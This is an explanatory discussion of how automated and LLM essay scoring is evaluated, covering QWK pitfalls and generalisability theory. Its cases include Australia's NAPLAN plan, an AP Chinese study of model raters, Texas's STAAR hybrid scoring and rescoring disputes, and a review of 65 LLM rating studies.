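Suppose two tasks have equally many essays. On task A, readers give a quarter of the essays a 1, half a 2 and a quarter a 3. On task B, they give a 4, a 5 and a 6 in the same proportions. A machine gives every essay on task A a 2 and every essay on task B a 5. Its scores never vary within a task, so its QWK on each task is 0. When the tasks are pooled, the human marks have a variance of 2.75 and the machine's scores 2.25, the covariance is 2.25, and both averages are 3.5, so QWK is 2 × 2.25 ÷ (2.75 + 2.25), or .90.

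A machine that scores essays using only the task they were written for, giving every essay on a task the same score, can achieve a higher pooled QWK than most pairs of human readers, even though it can't distinguish between essays on the same task. Converting every task to a common scale from 0 to 1 removes only some of this inflation, because some tasks still get higher marks than others. In the rubric study, a model could gain slightly in the same way by predicting from a rubric's wording that few schoolchildren will do well on it.

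Calculating QWK for each task and then averaging avoids the inflation, but large changes on individual tasks can still cancel out in the average. When Li and Ng gave PMAES the extra training on separate qualities, its average over the eight ASAP tasks barely changed, from .599 to .609, while task 8 rose from .418 to .609 and task 1 fell from .775 to .661. Anyone planning to use the system on one of those tasks needs the figure for that task.

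### Australia's plan to mark NAPLAN by machine

NAPLAN is a national test that Australian pupils take in years 3, 5, 7 and 9. Its writing section sometimes asks for a persuasive text and sometimes for a story. Markers score each script on ten criteria, such as audience, ideas and spelling. Nine of the criteria have the same names for both text types, but the fourth is "persuasive devices" for persuasive texts and "character and setting" for stories. Marking about 900,000 scripts a year takes months, and ACARA, the authority that runs the test, wanted schools to have results much sooner.

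ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015) reports a trial of four commercial engines on a single persuasive task that pupils in all four year levels had answered. The developers received 1,014 marked essays, and ACARA tested the engines on another 339. For the total score, the two sets of human markers agreed with a QWK of .79, and the engines' agreement with either set ranged from .72 to .82. ACARA found that these differences were within the margin of error. That margin was wide because there were so few essays, and the human figure could have been anywhere from .63 to .87. The report says that the engines still needed testing on stories, but concludes that automated scoring was "effective enough to play a central role" in moving NAPLAN online. According to ABC News (2020), the American company Pacific Metrics was due to mark essays with its engine,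 CRASE, in 2018.

The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union, asked Les Perelman to review the evidence. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, Perelman (2017) objected that ACARA had used a convenience sample (pupils who were easy to reach), set only one task, tested no stories, and had too few essays to check whether the engines treated groups of pupils differently. The format had also changed since the trial, with years 3 and 5 now given a different task from years 7 and 9. Perelman asked whether separating the younger and older pupils would make scoring harder.

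ACARA's figures show that this pooling problem could be serious. The median total score was 19.2 in year 3, 26.0 in year 5, 30.8 in year 7 and 33.3 in year 9, and average length rose from 118 words to 371. Suppose the four years were equally large and scores within each year had a standard deviation of 5 points, which is a guess. A machine that gave every pupil the typical score for their year would then have a QWK of about .70 with the human marks. It could estimate each pupil's year roughly from length alone.

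That may also explain a result that puzzled Perelman. The Lexile Writing Analyser, one of the four engines, agreed well with the markers on "ideas" and "audience", although it measures the general complexity of a text and takes no account of the question. Older pupils write more complex sentences and have better ideas, so an engine could do well on both criteria across years 3 to 9 without measuring either. Separate results for each year would have shown whether this happened.

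In December 2017 the Education Council, which brings together Australia's education ministers, decided not to use automated scoring for NAPLAN writing, but left open the possibility that it could reconsider if further research supported a change. The decision became public in January 2018.

Whether evidence from persuasive essays alone could have supported the plan depends on what has to carry over from one text type to the other. If an engine trained on persuasive essays were used to mark stories, ACARA would have needed a transfer test, which it did not have. But ACARA could train a new engine on human-marked scripts from each new task, and then only that procedure, rather than any single engine, would have to work for both text types.

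That is a more modest claim, but one persuasive task still couldn't establish it for stories, which have their own rubric and score ranges and a criterion that persuasive writing lacks. ACARA's *Review of the NAPLAN Writing Marking Rubrics* (2020) later found substantial agreement between the two rubrics, along with some differences. This similarity made the persuasive result a reason to expect success with stories, but the system still had to be tested on them.

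Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, in *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, report a larger ACARA study of more than 11,000 essays, collected in 2015 and 2016 on eight persuasive and four narrative tasks. They trained a separate CRASE model for each task and judged it mainly by the ETS limits on SMD and on the loss in QWK. CRASE passed overall on eleven of the twelve tasks. The exception was a narrative task on which it met the QWK limit for only six of the ten criteria, and which human markers had also found hard to mark. On the other three narrative tasks, CRASE missed the QWK limit only for paragraphing, and only on two of them.

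This is far better evidence about ACARA's actual plan than the 2015 trial, and it answers Perelman's objection about stories. It does not answer his question about groups of pupils, because the samples were too small to check them. Pacific Metrics, which was in line to do the marking, also carried out most of the statistical analysis. The ten marks that CRASE gave an essay were more closely correlated than the human markers' were, which matters because teachers use the separate marks to decide what to teach.

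Lazendic and colleagues also altered some scripts to see whether they could fool the scorers. One alteration added persuasive writing to a story, and both CRASE and the human markers raised the score.

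## The AP Chinese exam: a story and an email

To learn how much a score reflects the writer, researchers need each person to write several texts of more than one type, and several raters to mark them all. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, did this on a small scale with tasks from the Advanced Placement (AP) exam in Chinese, which American students can take for college credit.

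Thirty American college students learning Mandarin wrote two stories and two email replies, with 15 minutes for each. One story task showed four pictures of a woman who leaves her phone at an airport restaurant and runs back for it. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) reproduces one of the emails they answered, in which a friend asks how the climate is changing where the student lives. Two AP raters and seven language models gave every text an overall score from 0 to 6, plus separate scores for task completion, delivery (mainly whether the style suits the situation) and language use.

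The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. The researchers didn't train them on the exam, but the marking instructions included the rubric and sample answers at each score level.

### Splitting up the error

Classical test theory treats everything that separates a mark from the true score as a single error. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 monograph, splits that error by source.

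When several raters mark the same task, their scores vary because some students write better than others and some raters are more severe. Raters may also rank the students differently, as when one prefers Ana's text and another prefers Ben's. The remaining variation is error, such as a lapse of attention. With only one task, we can't tell a lasting preference from a lapse, but with a second task we can, because a rater who really favours Ana's writing will probably do so again.

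Adding tasks brings in more sources of variation. One task may be harder than another, a student may do better on one task than another, and a rater may be more lenient on one task than another. Researchers estimate the variance from each source by comparing averages. For example, they estimate the variance between writers by taking the variance of students' average scores and subtracting the part due to error.

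These are the estimates for the overall score, for one rater marking one text:

| Source of variance | People, stories | Models, stories | People, emails | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | .286 | .345 | .504 | .345 |
| Task difficulty | .090 | .037 | .103 | .000 |
| Rater severity | .091 | .036 | .096 | .000 |
| Writer × task | .093 | .130 | .297 | .433 |
| Writer × rater | .059 | .094 | .054 | .021 |
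| Task × rater | .000 | .070 | .004 | .188 |
| Residual | .068 | .311 | .088 | .396 |

The models' residual error was more than four times the people's on both text types. The zero for the models' severity on emails is misleading, because it doesn't mean that they were equally strict. GPT-3.5 had the highest average of the seven models on the first email (4.24) and the joint lowest on the second (3.07), while GPT-4o rose from 2.90 to 3.72. Their severity changed with the task, so it appears in the task × rater row. (Sampling error can also make an estimate negative, in which case Song and colleagues replaced it with zero.)

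### How many raters, and how many texts?

With these estimates, researchers can predict how reliable a student's average score would be with a different number of tasks (n_t) and raters (n_r). NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025) gives the formulas:

- Relative error = (writer × task) ÷ n_t + (writer × rater) ÷ n_r + residual ÷ (n_t × n_r)
- Absolute error = relative error + task ÷ n_t + rater ÷ n_r + (task × rater) ÷ (n_t × n_r)
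- Coefficient = writer variance ÷ (writer variance + error)

The relative coefficient uses relative error and measures how dependably the scores rank students. The absolute coefficient uses absolute error and matters when there is a pass mark, because a severe rater or a hard task can lower a whole class's scores below that mark.

If two models mark two emails by each student, the relative error is .433 ÷ 2 + .021 ÷ 2 + .396 ÷ 4, or .326, and the relative coefficient is .345 ÷ (.345 + .326), or .51. Using four models reduces the error to .271 and raises the coefficient to .56. Even with an unlimited number of models, the error would still include .433 ÷ 2, because extra raters can't change how a student happened to do on those two emails. The coefficient could not rise above .61, well short of the .80 that Song and colleagues used as their benchmark.

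The same calculation for other designs gives these relative coefficients:

| Design | People, stories | Models, stories | People, emails | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text, one rater | .57 | .39 | .53 | .29 |
| Two texts, two raters | .75 | .65 | .72 | .51 |
| Two texts, four raters | .80 | .73 | .74 | .56 |
| Four texts, two raters | .82 | .74 | .82 | .67 |
| Two texts, unlimited raters | .86 | .84 | .77 | .61 |

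Each student's work needs eight marks whether four raters mark two texts or two raters mark four. The choice hardly matters for stories, but for emails the extra texts help much more than the extra raters. Cheap machine marking therefore helps least where a student's performance varies most from task to task.

Human raters' lead over the models on stories nearly disappears under the absolute coefficient. With two texts and two raters, the coefficient is .61 for people and .59 for models, because one of the two people gave higher average scores than the other on all four tasks, by 0.3 to 0.55 of a point. On emails, it is .63 for people and .48 for models. The estimate of how much people differ in severity comes from only two raters, so another pair could easily change this result.

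### Results for each score

Song and colleagues concluded that people were more reliable overall. Averaging a student's story and email scores, with two tasks of each type and two raters, they reported relative coefficients of .81 for people and .71 for models. (The published variance estimates give about .68 for the models.) The results for the separate scores are more mixed. These are the relative coefficients for two texts and two raters:

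| Score | People, stories | Models, stories | People, emails | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | .75 | .65 | .72 | .51 |
| Task completion | .61 | .62 | .70 | .56 |
| Delivery | .63 | .66 | .61 | .42 |
| Language use | .60 | .60 | .63 | .48 |

The models were about as reliable as people on all three separate scores for stories, but people were clearly more reliable on every score for emails. Averaging the results for the two text types hides this difference.

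However, two of the models may have repeated one overall judgement instead of scoring each quality separately. On the first story, one model had the same average (3.76) and the same spread for all four scores. Another model's four scores matched in the same way on the second story.

### Are stories easier to score consistently?

Song and colleagues suggested that the pictures gave stories a clear structure, while emails required the models to understand social context. They didn't test either idea, and another of their results suggests a different explanation. Pairs of people and pairs of models both agreed more closely on the order of the emails than on the order of the stories. The average correlation between two people was .85 for emails and .75 for stories, and between two models it was .65 and .54.

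The stories' advantage appears only when a score has to predict how the student would do on another task of the same type. Students' relative standing changed much more between the two emails than between the two stories, which is the writer × task variance in the first table. This may be because retelling a set of pictures takes similar language each time, whereas a student who knows the words for one email's subject, such as climate change, may not know those for the next. The students also wrote the second set of texts a day after the first, so a good or bad day would count as a difference between tasks.

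The marking instructions may have mattered too. For the second story, they told the models to give 3 points to a student who covered three of the pictures and 4 to one who covered all four, a simple rule that could have made the scores more consistent. Oddly, the rubric in those instructions described an email, not a story.

Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, found something similar among Dutch pupils aged 11 and 12, but only for stories about personal experiences. Three tasks and three raters were enough for a relative coefficient of .70 on these stories, while adventure stories, persuasive letters and argumentative essays each needed at least five of both. They suspected that familiarity was the reason, since children often talk about their own experiences at school. They didn't test this, but the adventure stories show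 that asking for a story isn't enough to reach .70 with so few tasks and raters.

### Mixing people and models

Song and colleagues also projected that, for both text types, one person and two models would give a more reliable overall score than three models, with a larger difference for emails. A school that wants three marks per text would therefore do well to get one from a person.

On emails, scores from one person and two models were less reliable than scores from one person and one model. Song and colleagues averaged all the marks equally, so adding a second model cut the person's share of the score from a half to a third and gave more weight to the models, which were the less reliable raters. If the person's mark had kept half the weight, the second model could only have reduced the error, because the two models' individual errors would have partly cancelled out.

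### Consistent but wrong

The models' overall scores averaged about 0.6 of a point lower than the human scores on stories and 0.3 lower on emails. The gap was larger on stories even though the models' own scores were more reliable there. Comparing the models only with one another could not have revealed this gap.

*ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) gives a more extreme example. ChatGPT marked the same answers in five sessions, and its marks were highly consistent, with a generalisability coefficient of .93. But its average mark differed from the human marker's by more than the acceptable margin on 63% of the answers, and kappa was slightly below zero.

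Treating the seven models as interchangeable raters hides how different they were. Hua and colleagues compared each model's overall scores on the second email with each person's. GPT-4o's QWK was .86 with one person and .90 with the other, close to the .87 between the two people. Gemini 1.5 reached only .44 and .46. The AP study's coefficients for models apply to a model picked at random from a pool like this, but a school would try to pick the best one. These QWKs come from just 30 texts, so they are weak evidence about which model is best.

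A school that always uses the same models can treat them as fixed, meaning that it doesn't need the scores to hold for other models. Using simulated scores for short written requests, Kishore (2026) showed in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that treating three models as fixed raised the relative coefficient from .93 to .98, though the scores were the same.

Kishore had also programmed the simulated models to give longer answers higher scores than people did. The models' average still correlated at .88 with the human average and passed the usual ETS limits. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between machine and human scores with the length of each answer. A reliability study therefore can't replace the tests for length and padding.

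### How many tasks does a study of text type need?

With one story task and one email task, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the text type or from the particular tasks. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". In his invented example, a test has one narrative and one persuasive task, and its true relative coefficient is .78. Estimates from that test alone could range from .68 to .92, depending on whether the analyst treats the tasks as fixed. Marking more students' essays wouldn't narrow the range.

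The AP study had two tasks of each type, enough to separate the effect of text type from that of the individual task. But the exam always includes a story and an email, so the study treated text type as fixed, and its results don't cover arguments or reports.

To treat text type as a separate source of variance, a study needs the same students to write at least two tasks in each of at least two types. Four texts per student is the minimum for the calculation, but a variance estimated from only two types would be almost worthless, because it rests on a single difference. Even with three models, Kishore's estimate of the variance in their severity was .077, with a 95% interval from .02 to more than 4.

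In a more realistic design, Bouwer and colleagues had 67 pupils write three texts in each of four genres. Lasting differences between pupils accounted for only 10% of the variance in scores. Changes in the pupils' relative standing from genre to genre accounted for 4%, and changes from task to task within a genre for 19%. So a pupil's score on one persuasive letter was a poor guide even to their score on another.

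They estimated that ranking pupils with a relative coefficient of .70 would take 12 texts per pupil, three in each of four genres, with two raters for each text. Judging pupils against a fixed standard would take 24 texts, four in each of six genres, with three raters. An AP candidate writes only two texts, a story and an email.

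## The Texas state tests: automated scoring in operation

The AP study calculated how reliable different mixtures of human and machine scoring would be. Texas has used such a mixture on real examinations since December 2023. Its test, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), covers students from third grade through high school, and the results count toward the A to F grades that the state gives every school and district. If a school receives five failing grades in a row, the state must close it or appoint new managers.

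A redesign in 2023 gave the test six to seven times as many written answers. In 2024, the Texas Tribune reported that the Texas Education Agency had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 with automated scoring, which would save $15 million to $20 million a year. People still score all written answers on the Spanish version.

The best evidence on how the system works is the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which covers the English-language reading and writing tests of April 2024. Students wrote 6.5 million short answers and 3.2 million essays. Cambium Assessment, which runs the scoring engine, also evaluated it.

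### One essay's route to a score

A human rater scoring a seventh grader's essay gives it 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar and spelling. The state adds two raters' marks, so the essay can get up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions, or 10 in total.

The engine first checks for answers that get an automatic zero. These include blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mostly in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays at least 80% copied from the passage or the question. No person reads these answers unless someone later asks for a rescore.

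Our student's essay passes these checks, and the engine scores it with two models, one trained to predict the first rater's mark and the other the second rater's. Each model gives a probability to every possible mark, and the engine combines these into a probability for every possible total. Suppose both models give a 3 for ideas a probability of 60% and a 2 a probability of 40%. A total of 6 then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, a total of 5 has 48%, and a total of 4 has 16%. The engine picks the most likely total, which is 5, although each model gave a 3 the highest probability.

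This rule pulls scores away from the ends of the scale. If the two models assign the same probability to a 3, the engine gives a 6 only when that probability is more than two-thirds. Two people with the same leanings would both give a 3 about a third of the time.

Say the engine gives her 5 for ideas and 3 for conventions. Her essay can still go to people for any of these reasons:

- The system picks it at random, as it does with about a tenth of the answers that did not get an automatic zero.
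- Something about it is unusual. It may contain many words that the engine has not met in training, the two models may be more than a point apart, or it may be very short for its score.
- The engine has low confidence in its score. A separate formula estimates how likely the score is to match a human one, and the lowest tenth go to people.

Human raters don't see the engine's score when they mark the essay, and their score replaces it. If two raters differ by more than a point on ideas or conventions, an expert marks that part and the state doubles the expert's mark. Unusual essays go straight to experts.

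If none of this applies, the 8 is still provisional. A few days after the test closed in 2024, Cambium refitted the engine to the human marks received by then and used the new version to rescore everything. The old version was trained on field tests, which for the essays dated from 2022, so it was reasonable to refit the engine to reflect how students now wrote and how raters now marked. If the new version has low confidence in our student's essay, the essay goes to human raters. Otherwise the new engine score is final.

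The two versions flagged different answers, which is why low confidence accounts for more than a tenth of the total:

| What decided the score | Essays | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic zero | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| People: random choice | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| People: unusual answer | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| People: low confidence | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| The engine's score | 60.8% | 70.4% |

People therefore decided 28% of the 9.7 million scores.

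The random sample must exclude essays with automatic zeros, because it makes up 9.0% of all essays but 10% of those left after the zeros are removed. About 320,000 essays therefore got a zero with no human check. Many of these zeros need no check, but the rule on copying requires judgement, and nearly one in ten third graders got a zero under the rule on length. In all, 15.7% of third-grade essays got an automatic zero, the largest share of any grade.

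### The limits and the results

Cambium took most of its acceptance limits from the ETS framework described earlier, including a QWK no more than .10 below that of two human raters and an SMD of no more than .15. It took another from a group of states that had tested automated scoring in 2015, which allowed exact agreement to fall by no more than 5.25 percentage points. The essay totals have no second pair of raters to compare with, so Cambium required only a QWK of at least .70 and the same SMD limit.

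Every question passed on the random sample. For the essay totals, QWK ranged from .81 to .92, while exact agreement ranged from 49% to 61%.

Both figures can be true because the errors are small compared with the spread of the scores. For ideas in fourth grade, the engine matched the human total on 49.3% of essays, missed by one point on 40.1% and by more on 10.6%. The human totals had a standard deviation of 1.92 and the engine's 1.86, so if the scores were shuffled at random, the average squared gap between them would be about 7.2. The reported QWK of .87 implies that the actual average was about 0.9. Most misses were by a single point on a seven-value scale, and about a quarter of the essays got a 0 while others got a 5 or a 6.

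The .70 limit is also easier to meet here than at ETS, because it applies to the sum of two raters' marks. A stricter test compares each model with the single rater it was meant to predict. On the random sample, the average QWK across the 16 essay marks (two for each of eight grades) was .76 for the first model and .79 for the second, against .74 between the two raters. By that measure, the engine agrees with a rater about as well as a second trained person does, or slightly better.

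Most of the sampled essays on which the engine performed worst would have gone to human raters anyway. On essays flagged for low confidence, exact agreement averaged 38%, compared with 56% on the random sample. From these figures, exact agreement on the essays that the engine scored alone was probably about 60%. The human raters also agreed less with each other on the flagged essays, where their average QWK was .27 lower, but the system treats their scores on these essays as final.

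The engine's scores for the flagged essays were also pulled towards the middle. In ninth grade, human scorers gave 18% of these essays full marks for conventions, while the engine gave full marks to 1%. Routing the essays to human scorers corrects this. The pattern was much weaker in the whole random sample, where human scorers gave full marks to 26% of essays and the engine to 20%.

### Results by student group

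The agency reported results separately for girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, students from poorer families, and emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. Averaged over the grades, QWK for ideas was between .87 and .89 in every group, and for conventions between .82 and .84. The average engine score was always within .04 standard deviations of the average human score.

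The results for single questions are more useful than these averages. All of them stayed within the .15 limit, but 10 of the 224 group comparisons in Texas exceed the stricter limit of .10 that ETS used for groups. Seven of these come from one third-grade short-answer question, on which the engine scored every group higher than people did. The other three are for essay conventions, where the engine scored white third graders .15 lower than people did, white ninth graders .13 lower and third-grade boys .11 lower.

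One tenth-grade short-answer question missed the limit on exact agreement for boys and for emergent bilingual students. The results show no sign of a gap like the one for test takers from mainland China on the GRE. But the agency gave no separate results for Asian students or students with disabilities, and this check could not have detected a bias that the engine shared with the raters.

Exact agreement for ideas was 57% for emergent bilingual students and 51% for white students, but QWK was the same for both groups. Exact agreement will rise if more of a group's essays are near the bottom of the scale, where a zero is often easy to recognise, so the higher figure probably doesn't mean the engine is better at scoring emergent bilingual students' essays.

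### Two problems in the test of the engine

Cambium refitted the engine before all the human marks had arrived. When two raters disagree, the answer goes to an expert and takes longer to mark, so the first marks to arrive were mostly for answers on which the raters agreed. The Texas Education Agency acknowledged in a footnote that this made agreement between human raters look "falsely high".

The second problem is that the refitting data came from the random sample, on which Cambium later reported its main results. Some of those results therefore show how well the engine reproduces marks it has already seen. Cambium had also set aside 15% of the refitting data as a held-out sample, so the two can be compared. These are averages over the 16 essay marks:

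| | Held-out essays | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Number of essays | 7,485 | 287,827 |
| Engine and human totals: exact agreement | 56% | 56% |
| Engine and human totals: QWK | .87 | .86 |
| Two raters: QWK | .81 | .74 |
| First model and first rater: QWK | .77 | .76 |
| Second model and second rater: QWK | .81 | .79 |

The engine's results are nearly the same on the held-out essays and the random sample, but the human raters' QWK is higher on the held-out essays. The engine is therefore no better than a second rater there, but it is ahead on the random sample. Exact agreement between the raters was nearly the same in both samples (68% and 67%), so the held-out essays probably lack large disagreements, and removing a few of those raises QWK a lot. The random sample is the fairer basis for comparing the engine with a second rater.

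The similar results don't prove that reusing the training answers was harmless. The held-out essays were easier, and the random sample included essays used in training. Each should raise the engine's score on its own set, so the two effects could cancel out in the comparison. For the essays, though, the effect of reuse can't be large. Cambium used 17% of the random sample for refitting and fitted the models to 70% of that, or about 12% of the sample. Even if exact agreement were ten points higher on those essays, the overall figure would rise by only about one point.

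The short-answer results are less certain because Cambium used 29% of the random sample for refitting, and half of it for one ninth-grade question. One tenth-grade question failed the limit on exact agreement in the held-out sample, where the engine agreed with people on 77.0% of answers and two people agreed with each other on 84.1%. On the random sample the engine reached 79.5%, just enough to pass. The difference is larger than sampling error would normally produce, so the question may have passed because the engine had been refitted on some of the same answers.

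Cambium could settle this by reporting results for the 237,618 randomly sampled essays it never used for refitting, and likewise for the short answers. Those essays would include more than their share of hard cases, so the results would be slightly pessimistic, which is safer than being optimistic.

During the test, Cambium produced four reports a day for the state. They showed how many answers went to people and why, and how closely the engine agreed with people on the random, unusual and low-confidence answers. The agreement figures could only be as current as the human marks. By the time of refitting, Cambium had usable marks for only 6% of the random sample of tenth-grade essays, and the agency listed faster return of marks among the things to improve.

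### Rescoring requests

A school district or parent who doubts a score can pay $50 for a person to mark the answer again, and the state waives the fee if the score goes up. Requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had given 58% of the original scores and people 42%.

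Many district leaders read such figures as a measure of the engine's errors. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal, 2025) reports that Dallas sent 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025 and 35% received higher scores. At one Dallas high school, seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. The superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, called two years of such results a pattern.

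But the requests are not a random sample of scores, and the rules make increases more likely. Districts choose answers that look too low, and because a failed request costs $50, they have a reason to send only promising ones. The share of requests that succeeded fell from about 28% in 2025, when the agency was still reviewing some of them, to about 21% in 2026, as one would expect if districts sent the strongest cases first.

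The state also doesn't allow a rescore to lower a score. This rule alone would produce many increases even if the original marks were accurate on average. On the random sample, the engine's and human totals for an essay mark differed 44% of the time, though their averages were nearly equal. A fresh human reading would therefore raise roughly one engine mark in five and lower about as many, but only the increases would count.

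The 58% is also hard to interpret. The engine decided 72% of all scores in 2024. If its share was similar in 2026, human scores were raised, proportionally, nearly twice as often as computer scores. This doesn't show that people are worse markers, because they get the borderline answers, on which the next reader is more likely to disagree. A fair comparison would need the number of requests of each type and would have to allow for how hard the answers were to score.

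The agency's main defence is that few scores changed. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's article, puts the figure at less than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests. This is also a poor measure of error, because nobody marked most of the other answers a second time. In the agency's random sample, disagreements were far more common than that, though most were by a single point.

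The agency's other arguments are better. An official told one superintendent that rescoring had changed both human and machine marks, and that the differences reflected "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". A spokesperson said that marking every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and delay the results. The agency also distinguishes the engine from chatbots because the engine doesn't learn from one answer to the next. That is accurate, although the engine does change once, when Cambium refits it.

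In July 2025, a Texas appeals court sided with the state against districts that argued automated scoring made the test invalid. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore shows whether the computer and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" That is true of any single answer, but rescoring many randomly chosen answers, with marks allowed to go up or down, could still show whether the engine was systematically harsher than human scorers.

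The random sample comes closest to such a test, and it is evidence against the districts' complaint that the engine gives too many zeros. The complaint began with the December 2023 tests, when Lewisville's superintendent reported a "drastic increase" in zeros. The agency replied that many students were retaking the test and that the new rubric allowed a zero for a real but incoherent answer. In the spring 2024 random sample, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did in all eight grades. In fifth grade, the engine gave zeros to 38% of essays, while people gave zeros to 47%. This comparison does not include the automatic zeros.

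Automatic zeros might also explain why some scores rose so much on rescoring. Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests in 2025, and 85% came back higher, nearly 40% of them by four points or more out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of third-grade requests succeeded. Careful selection of tests and ordinary scoring disagreement can't easily account for increases that large, since the engine was more than one point out on only about 7% of third-grade marks in the 2024 random sample. A wrongly applied automatic zero would produce a large increase, and third grade had the most automatic zeros in 2024. This is a guess, because the Dallas figures don't show how the original scores arose, but the state could check it by listing how each score it later raised was first decided.

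No third grader received full credit for the 2026 essay, according to *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, published by ATPE, a Texas teachers' association. The engine's tendency to give few top totals might contribute, but the task, the rubric or the raters' training is a likelier explanation, because people marked about a quarter of the answers and gave no full marks either.

Since December 2025 the state has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). This uses human scorers where a point matters most, and districts no longer have to risk $50 to have those essays rescored. But it covers only students just below a boundary, not those just above it, so it can correct scores that are too low but not scores that are too high. A state law, House Bill 8, will require certain tests to be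 automatically rescored by hand from the 2027–28 school year.

In September 2026 the state also raised the scores of about 27,200 students, but the change did not involve the engine, which marks only the longer answers. The Texas Tribune reported that staff, in their yearly review of questions answered with a number, word or short phrase, had decided to accept some answers that the original rules rejected. An agency spokesperson gave the example of "ferst" for "first".

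### A fault that a teacher found

In 2025, automated scoring gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of the roughly 750,000 essays on Massachusetts's state tests. The error was discovered after a teacher noticed scores that didn't fit the essays.

The argument in Texas is mostly about borderline marks, spread thinly over millions of answers, whereas in Massachusetts a small group of essays got the wrong scores. Statistics for the whole test are bad at detecting that kind of fault. If a state with this fault had people mark a random 10% of its essays, as Texas does, the sample would contain about 75,000 essays, about 140 of them wrongly scored. Exact agreement would fall by no more than 0.2 percentage points. If each of those essays had lost four points, the average score would drop by less than a hundredth of a point. Changes this small would be within every acceptance limit in this section.

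Someone would have to read individual essays to find the fault, starting with those where the engine and human marks differ most, and check whether they came from the same day, school or question. Texas's routing rules would help with only some faults. The rule for unusual scores flags short essays with high marks and essays on which the two models disagree. If both models gave a long, competent essay a very low mark, that rule wouldn't flag it, and a person would see it only by chance or because the engine had low confidence. Teachers are well placed to notice such a case because they know how their students write, provided they can see the essay as well as the score.

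### "Within one point"

In November 2026 the company CoGrader announced that its AI grader for STAAR had scored 98.3% of 1,764 answers within one point of the official score, according to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026). This measure is called adjacent agreement, and its meaning depends heavily on the type of question.

One of the short answers on each STAAR reading test is worth one point, so any two scores are within a point of each other and adjacent agreement is always 100%. The other is worth two points, and a program that gave every student a 1 would also reach 100%. Seventh-grade essays are scored from 0 to 6 for ideas, and a program that always gave a 3 would have been within a point of the human total on only about half the essays in the 2024 random sample. The state's engine had adjacent agreement of 87% to 93% on the essay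 marks.

The announcement calls the answers both "essays" and "constructed responses", a term that Texas also uses for short answers. The 98.3% figure would be impressive if all 1,764 answers were essays, but much of it would be guaranteed if many were short answers. A school would need separate results for each type of question, including exact agreement, QWK and the average difference from the official scores.

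A one-point error also matters on this test. Under the rule Texas adopted in December 2025, the state has an essay marked again if the score is one point short of the next performance level.

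## Sixty-five studies of language models as essay raters

CoGrader's 98.3% is one of many agreement figures for AI graders. Many others come from small studies in which researchers give a language model some essays and a rubric, then compare its scores with human scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 65 such studies, dating from January 2022 to August 2025, in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*.

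The reviewers searched databases in education, psychology and engineering, along with a preprint archive, and found 291 records. A manual search added 18. After removing duplicates, they screened 248 abstracts and read 106 reports in full. Studies qualified if they were in English, used a generative model such as GPT-4 to rate essays, and reported at least one numerical measure of agreement with human scores. Networks trained on marked essays, such as BERT, didn't count. Several coders recorded each study's writers, language, task, rubric, models and results, and the lead author coded every study a second time.

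The studies cover a narrow part of what schools mark. The essays were in English in 53 of them, and 55 used language-learning tasks. Only seven tested knowledge of a subject such as physics, and only three involved primary pupils, so little here applies directly to the work of a history teacher or a teacher of eight-year-olds.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with most values between 0.30 and 0.80. An earlier version of the synthesis gave the range as −0.10 to 0.97 and took both ends from different studies, which suggests that comparable figures are hard to extract from these reports.

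Li and colleagues decided not to calculate an average. Forty studies reported QWK and 20 reported a correlation, and the two measures aren't interchangeable. Many studies gave several figures, sometimes dozens, for different models and marking instructions, while some published only their best result. In one study, QWK ranged from .03 to .59 depending on the model, the instructions and the essays. An average would have depended heavily on which figures researchers chose to publish, so Li and colleagues were right to leave it out. Without one, though, the synthesis can't show which differences between studies matter, as they acknowledge.

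### Two statistics for the same scores

The .97 at the top of the range is probably an artefact. Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?*, tested nine language models on 14 writing tasks from the Hewlett essays and a Cambridge English exam. Llama 3, given three marked examples, got a QWK of .970 and a Pearson correlation of .548, but QWK can't exceed the correlation when both describe the same scores. Llama 2 without examples is odder still, with a QWK of .858 and a correlation of .049, which means its scores barely tracked the human ones.

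Oketch and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the most likely cause is the pooling problem described earlier. The top mark was 3 on some tasks and 60 on another, and the researchers converted scores to a range from 0 to 1. If they calculated the correlation on the converted scores and QWK on the original ones, QWK would mostly measure whether a model used the right scale for each task.

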